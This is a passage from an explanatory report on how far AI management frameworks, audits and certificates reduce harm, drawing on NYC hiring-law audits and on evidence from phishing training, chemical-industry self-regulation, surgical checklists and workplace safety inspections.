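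ISO/IEC 42006 sets a clearer rule for certifiers, who may not advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if they call the work an "inspection" or "assessment". The insurer therefore could not hire the same firm to build its AI management system and certify it.

Even then, the insurer chooses and pays the certifier, so the certifier has a reason to keep the insurer happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, recommends disclosing financial relationships, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and adopting new payment models. These measures would also be useful for ordinary AI audits, though smaller buyers might struggle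 to pay for them.

Auditors' own use of AI creates a newer problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42006 covers impartiality but not whether the auditor's AI tools share an underlying model with the system they are checking. If they do, both may make the same mistake, for example about a returns policy. The paper also points out that a company that preserves its logs may still be able to alter them, so an auditor should ask who has permission to edit them.

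### Audits under New York City's hiring law

New York City has produced an unusually large public collection of AI audits. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell job applicants that they use such a tool.

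The main figure in a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, though other laws against discrimination would apply.

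For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Employers have wide discretion over whether their tools are covered by the law, so the researchers couldn't calculate how many failed to comply. For example, the law covers a tool whose score counts for more than any other criterion, but may not cover the same tool at a company that gives the score less weight.

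In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) went on to collect 116 audits published by November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. They found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with *Null Compliance*, in which 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. For example, if an audit had 20 independent ratios and each had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one was below 0.8 would be 56%.

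A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded sex, the selection rate for women lies between these limits:

women selected ÷ (women who applied + x) and (women selected + x) ÷ (women who applied + x)

The lower limit is the result if all the applicants of unrecorded sex were women whom the tool rejected, and the upper limit is the result if they were all women whom it selected. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 27% (40 ÷ 150) to 60% (90 ÷ 150). If the men's rate is still 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, compared with the published 0.8.

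The researchers acknowledge that these are extreme cases. Under them, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. Either way, a reader who sees only the published ratio would be too confident in it.

Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. When an employer lacks enough real data, the law allows test data, which 16% of the audit reports used. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so this procedure would make almost any tool look fair, including a badly biased one. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything, although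 a company might not publish a failure.

The city's checks on these audits were weak too. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 of the published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, though it didn't establish that all 17 broke the law. The department also hadn't followed its formal procedure for these reviews, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

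Many of these weaknesses come from vague requirements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes explicit criteria for the employer's governance and risk assessment as well as the impact ratios, which would make audits more comparable. However, an employer could meet the governance criteria and still use a biased tool, as is also the case with ISO certification.

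*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on auditing whole AI systems and found that over half of the documents specified no role for the auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these findings describe the research better than the practice of working auditors.

The New York audits show that legally requiring an audit doesn't guarantee a good one, but they don't show that outside audits are useless. An employer that wants a better audit can require the auditor to use data on the employer's own recent applicants, report how many of them have missing data, and state before starting what result would count as a failure.

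### Improving the auditors

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying the people who do the work, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. A consortium is to write a code of ethics, define the necessary skills and work out what information auditors need from the companies they examine. Auditors often can't get that information because the companies worry about revealing trade secrets or don't keep suitable records.

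Work on the new profession is under way, but it is too early to expect better audits. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the computing institute BCS leads that work, while techUK, a trade association, leads the industry advisory group. Better qualifications should help prevent mistakes such as using random test data, but they would do less to stop clients from withholding information or choosing a lenient auditor.

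The large accounting firms already have experience in ordinary auditing, but the Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally measured whether their automated tools improved audit quality. The review examined how these firms, which include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, approve the software they use to audit accounts, some of which had begun to include AI. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, and most had well-established approval processes. Where firms monitored use at all, they mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically to manage software licences.

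The regulator found evidence of design but not of outcomes, even at firms that sell advice on monitoring AI. The review mostly describes practice in 2024. The firms were planning to improve their monitoring and adapt their approval processes to AI, and some may have done so since. A buyer could ask any of these firms what it has measured, and a firm that can answer well would have an advantage over its competitors.

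### Whether certified companies have fewer incidents

RAND Europe, a research institute, studied AI labels and codes of conduct in 2022 for Microsoft and recommended evaluating their outcomes over time. Four years later, no published study appears to compare incidents at companies with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

The nearest work is *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed about their risks. It combined three public databases and used language models to label the incidents, including which company had supplied or deployed each system. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

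This method could make a study of certificates much faster, because linking incidents to companies is slow. But *Whose Risks Count?* starts from incidents, so it can't provide incident rates for companies that had none. Researchers would need a list of certified companies and a similar group without certificates, including companies with no recorded incidents. They would also need each certificate's date and scope, to avoid attributing a chatbot's safety to a certificate that covers only warehouse software.

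Even a clear difference between certified and uncertified companies would be hard to interpret, because they probably also differ in size, use of AI and quality of management. Until a study accounts for these factors, a buyer has no good basis for assuming that a certified supplier causes less harm.

### What the law gives a framework

A framework can have legal value even if nobody has shown that it reduces harm. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. This is a reasonable incentive to look for problems. A sales presentation about NIST would not be enough for the defence, and a consultancy's own framework would help mainly by getting the company to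 comply with a recognised one.

The defence is also narrow. The Texas law is mostly about deliberate misuse, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The defence wouldn't protect the retailer from a customer who sued because the chatbot gave her the wrong returns period. In a similar Canadian case in 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company could offer a certificate as evidence of reasonable care, but records of testing the chatbot's refund answers would be more relevant.

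Colorado legislators passed an AI Act in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. As passed, the Act offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect, so a company hoping to use that defence should check the current law before paying for a certificate.

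In the EU, following a harmonised standard can give a company a legal presumption that its high-risk AI system meets the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, but only if the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide this presumption by itself, and the security company Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance* warns that the standard is not "a standalone legal pass". It covers how a company manages AI, whereas the Act's conformity rules apply to particular systems.

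For most high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. Deloitte offers to help with these declarations. A buyer who sees a conformity mark on a hiring tool should ask who did the assessment. Although the declaration is the provider's own claim, it is stronger than a marketing claim because the provider faces legal penalties if the system doesn't comply.

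Few companies have a legal duty to get an outside audit of their AI. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only for large developers of the most advanced models. The retailer, the insurer and the bank would not need an audit merely because they use a chatbot.

Regulators can act against companies that make unsupported claims about AI even without an AI-specific law. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision, alleging that the company lacked evidence for its advertised claim that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53% accurate on general content when tested.

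Both cases depended on how the product performed. A company that adopts a framework and then advertises that its AI "doesn't discriminate" would need to support that claim with results from the AI, such as selection rates for comparable applicants. A certificate for its management system would probably not be enough.

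## What studies of similar programmes in other fields found

No published study appears to compare harm at companies with and without an AI framework, but researchers have made such comparisons for older programmes in office security, chemical manufacturing, surgery and workplace safety. These programmes share many features with the AI frameworks, including written policies, controls, training, self-assessment and sometimes a certificate. Unlike most of AI, their fields also have routine counts of harm, such as pounds of toxic chemicals released or deaths within 30 days of an operation.

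Comparing the five programmes below helps explain why some succeed, because their results differed. They are not a random sample, so the share that succeeded is a poor guide to an AI programme's chance of success.

### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page with either tips or an interactive exercise. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

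Averaged over the ten emails in the study, about 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the training groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails: 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake Outlook password reset, and 30.8% fell for a fake change to the vacation policy. An attacker may need only one click, and about 308 of every 1,000 people in the training groups clicked on the vacation email, compared with about 310 in the control group.

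These figures show that before-and-after comparisons can mislead. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August would see its click rate fall from 31% to 2%, and could credit the training even if every employee had ignored it.

Most employees more or less ignored the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than people who were offered one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who finished a page of tips did no better than those who didn't. But answering every question in an exercise takes more patience than clicking a button at the bottom of a page, so finishing the exercise may be a better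 sign that someone was already careful.

Employees also had to take a security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This suggests that the course did little, but a benefit that never faded would produce the same pattern, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

The trial's main weaknesses are that it covers one organisation and counts clicks rather than stolen passwords. The 1.7-point average also includes employees who had not yet clicked on anything and so had never seen the training. The effect on people who did see it could be larger, but an organisation that pays for such a programme needs it to protect the whole workforce.

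An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed about 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), training helped a little. According to Ho and colleagues, it helped no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again, so the benefit probably came from the reminder rather than the lesson. The 2021 trial also found that when staff reported suspicious emails, the organisation could detect phishing campaigns without much extra work.

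### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, the programme in this section most like a trustworthy AI framework. It had ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. Members had to adopt the codes but could choose their own pollution targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

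King and Lenox compared members with non-members using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis of changes within the same company or facility over time, membership made no clear difference. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so the stricter analysis was based on few changes in membership.

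Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in this period. A member that halved its emissions could have sincerely credited Responsible Care, even though non-members were improving at least as fast.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. If they joined because they found it hard to cut pollution, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies join as a whole, so pressure on one plant can bring in all the others. For example, local politics in New Jersey might persuade a company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The researchers used such cases to estimate the effect of membership itself on pollution.

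*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), the published version, covers 3,278 plants and found that membership of Responsible Care did not reduce pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%. The main weakness is that the results depend heavily on the statistical correction. Without it, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants during the 1990s and by 2.6% at other plants, which would make Responsible Care look very successful.

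Accidents followed a different pattern. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), it found fewer accidents among members than among non-members between 1988 and 2001. The different pattern for accidents makes sense if companies mainly act on harms they bear themselves. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the air pollution.

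In 2005, the association began to require independent certification. Li and colleagues compared accidents before and after the change at 1,460 facilities and found no significant effect. They also cite a study in which members cut pollution more than non-members did once certification began. Certification may therefore have helped with pollution, where the voluntary programme had been failing, but added little on accidents, where the programme had already done some good.

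### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Staff confirm basic points aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. These include the patient's identity, any allergies, and whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

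The researchers also tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. This change in care makes the fall in deaths more believable, because it is evidence of operation as well as outcome. But the study had no comparison group, and the staff knew they were being studied, which can make people more careful for a while.

Ontario's government then required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, which allowed a much larger test of it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist's introduction, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

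The Ontario data are compatible with anything from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, so they don't prove that the checklist is useless. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points were real and due to the checklist, the checklist would save 60 lives per 100,000 operations, which is a lot for something so cheap. The study does rule out a halving of deaths in Ontario.

Several differences may explain the smaller effect. Ontario's patients had a lower risk to begin with, since about 60% of them went home the same day. The province also required no formal team training, whereas the eight hospitals had a local leader, a full-time data collector and a visit from the researchers.

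The hospitals may not have used the checklist properly either. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, though staff may have skipped items more often when a patient was in immediate danger.

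### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and outside bodies certified companies against it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it set requirements for a company's procedures rather than its results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined whether certified workplaces were safer. According to the working version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, they combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government injury data.

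Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because safer companies seek certificates or because the work of getting certified prevents injuries. The study seems to have found both. Bureau Veritas reports that certification attracted safer organisations, and BSI reports 20% fewer injuries and illnesses after adoption. Both companies sell these certificates and have an interest in publicising the study.

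The two reasons can combine, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose certified workplaces have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have 5. If the certified workplaces had a rate of 3.75 before they applied, and certification then reduced it by 20% to 3, selection accounts for 1.25 of the 2-injury gap and certification for 0.75.

A certificate that safe companies tend to hold helps a buyer choose between suppliers, even if certification itself prevents nothing. But a company deciding whether to pay for certification should care only about its effect on safety.

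Some of the 20% may be due to selection, which is the study's main weakness. Companies chose whether to get certified, and those that did may also have hired a new safety manager or replaced old machines in the same year. Still, this is the most encouraging result for ISO/IEC 42001. Li and colleagues also cite two studies in which companies certified to ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, improved their environmental performance.

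### Random inspections in California

The best evidence of a benefit comes from government inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the paper, the study compared how injuries changed over time in each group.

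Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or put companies out of business.

Random selection matters because inspectors often visit the workplaces with the worst recent records. Some of those workplaces had a bad year by luck and would improve without a visit. Similarly, a company that buys an AI programme just after an embarrassing failure will probably have a better year even if the programme has no effect.

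The study covers one state, and it can't separate the effect of the visit from that of the threatened penalty. Employers might also have become less willing to report injuries after an inspection. But serious injuries are harder to hide than minor ones, so the large fall in compensation costs suggests that under-reporting isn't the main explanation.

### What the successful programmes had in common

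The table compares the programmes on the features that seem most likely to matter. Responsible Care and the checklist each have two rows because the way people ran them changed.

| Programme | What it required | Who checked | Consequence for failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | A page or exercise after each click | The employer's software | None for the employee's job | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
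| Responsible Care before 2005 | Over 100 practices, with self-chosen targets | Members, later their peers | No expulsions by 2000 | Fewer accidents, no cut in pollution |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | A certified management system | Independent certifiers | No certificate | No clear change in accidents, less pollution in one study |
| Checklist, eight hospitals | 19 items | Trained data collectors | None reported | Deaths down from 1.5% to 0.8% |
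| Checklist, Ontario | A similar list | The hospitals | Published figures on use | No significant change |
| Safety certificate | The company's own procedures | Certifiers | No certificate | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Inspections | Legal safety standards | Government inspectors | Penalties | 9% fewer injuries |

A specific control helps because people can check whether it was carried out. Responsible Care's requirement of "ongoing reduction" was so vague that members could comply without cutting their most toxic emissions. But Ontario's checklist was about as specific as the original, so specific wording isn't enough.

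What an organisation counts also matters. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it almost every time. In the eight-hospital study, data collectors recorded deaths and complications, and the researchers told each local leader where care was falling short before the checklist was introduced. A company that tracks the share of staff who have completed AI training is, like Ontario, measuring whether people followed a procedure, and should expect a similarly high figure.

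The effects of outside checks and consequences are hard to separate because programmes tend to have both or neither. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute twice showed its assessments to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King names outside pressure and impartial evaluation as features of effective programmes.

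We can't tell from seven rows which feature matters most, because the programmes differ in many other ways and the studies differ in quality. Only the phishing trials and the inspection study used random assignment. The inspections, which had both an outside check and a penalty, reduced injuries, while the phishing training, which had neither, reduced clicks slightly or not at all. That fits the idea that checks and penalties matter, but making an employer repair a machine is also very different from showing an employee a web page.

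### Whether the results apply to AI

The argument for applying these results to AI is that they depend on how people and companies behave rather than on the technology. An employee who closes a phishing lesson within ten seconds will probably click through a lesson on chatbots just as fast. A claims handler with sixty letters to approve has the same reason to tick the box without doing the check as a surgical team running late.

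Companies' incentives are similar too. The chemical industry created Responsible Care to repair its reputation, and reputation is also the main reason companies in the UK buy AI assurance. King and Lenox warn that a voluntary programme can become a "smoke screen" when outsiders can't measure each member's performance, because good and bad companies then look alike. This fairly describes AI frameworks today, since their publishers mostly leave the thresholds to the client, as Responsible Care did, and outsiders rarely see the results.

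If AI follows the pattern in pollution and accidents, a voluntary framework without outside checks will probably do more to stop a retailer's chatbot from promising refunds the retailer doesn't owe than from refusing refunds it does owe, because only the first error costs the retailer money.

The comparison is also doubtful because AI systems change much faster than operating rooms. Checking a patient's identity will be as useful in ten years as it is now, but a company may replace its language model twice in a year, and a control designed for the old model's mistakes can miss the new one's.

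The phishing trials may also understate how well AI training works. Phishing interrupts people who are trying to do something else, whereas checking the AI's draft is part of a claims handler's job. Attackers also design their emails to fool people, while most AI errors aren't deliberate. But a fluent wrong answer can be just as convincing as a fake email. The phishing results are a reason to run a comparable trial of AI training, which is still lacking, but they can't replace one.

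Poor compliance should be a much smaller problem for automatic controls such as filters than it was for the surgical checklist. A hospital can't easily make a tired team read every item aloud, but a company can program its system to check every message and record the result. Compliance with human review will probably be as poor as it was with the checklist.

The largest difference is that AI has poorer records of harm. US chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions, and hospitals record deaths after surgery in a database whether or not anyone blames the surgeon, but the public records of AI incidents depend largely on what journalists find. King and Lenox wrote that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible", and AI is currently one of those industries. Poor records may weaken the programmes as well as the research, since customers and regulators can't press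 a company about unrecorded harm.

The lessons about incentives and self-reporting should carry over to AI better than the sizes of the effects. It is reasonable to expect that companies that grade themselves will report high marks, and that training that staff can skip will have little effect. But the 9% reduction in harm from safety inspections is not a reason to expect the same reduction from AI inspections.

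Outsiders can also test AI more easily than factories or operating rooms, because they often don't need to go inside. Suppose a consumer regulator listed 800 companies with customer-service chatbots and chose 400 at random. It would ask each of those 400 chatbots 100 questions about the company's published refund policy, tell the company which answers were wrong, and fine any company that failed to correct them within a month. Six months later, it would ask all 800 chatbots a new set of questions. The difference in error rates between the two groups would show whether the inspections had worked, and the companies wouldn't need to report anything.
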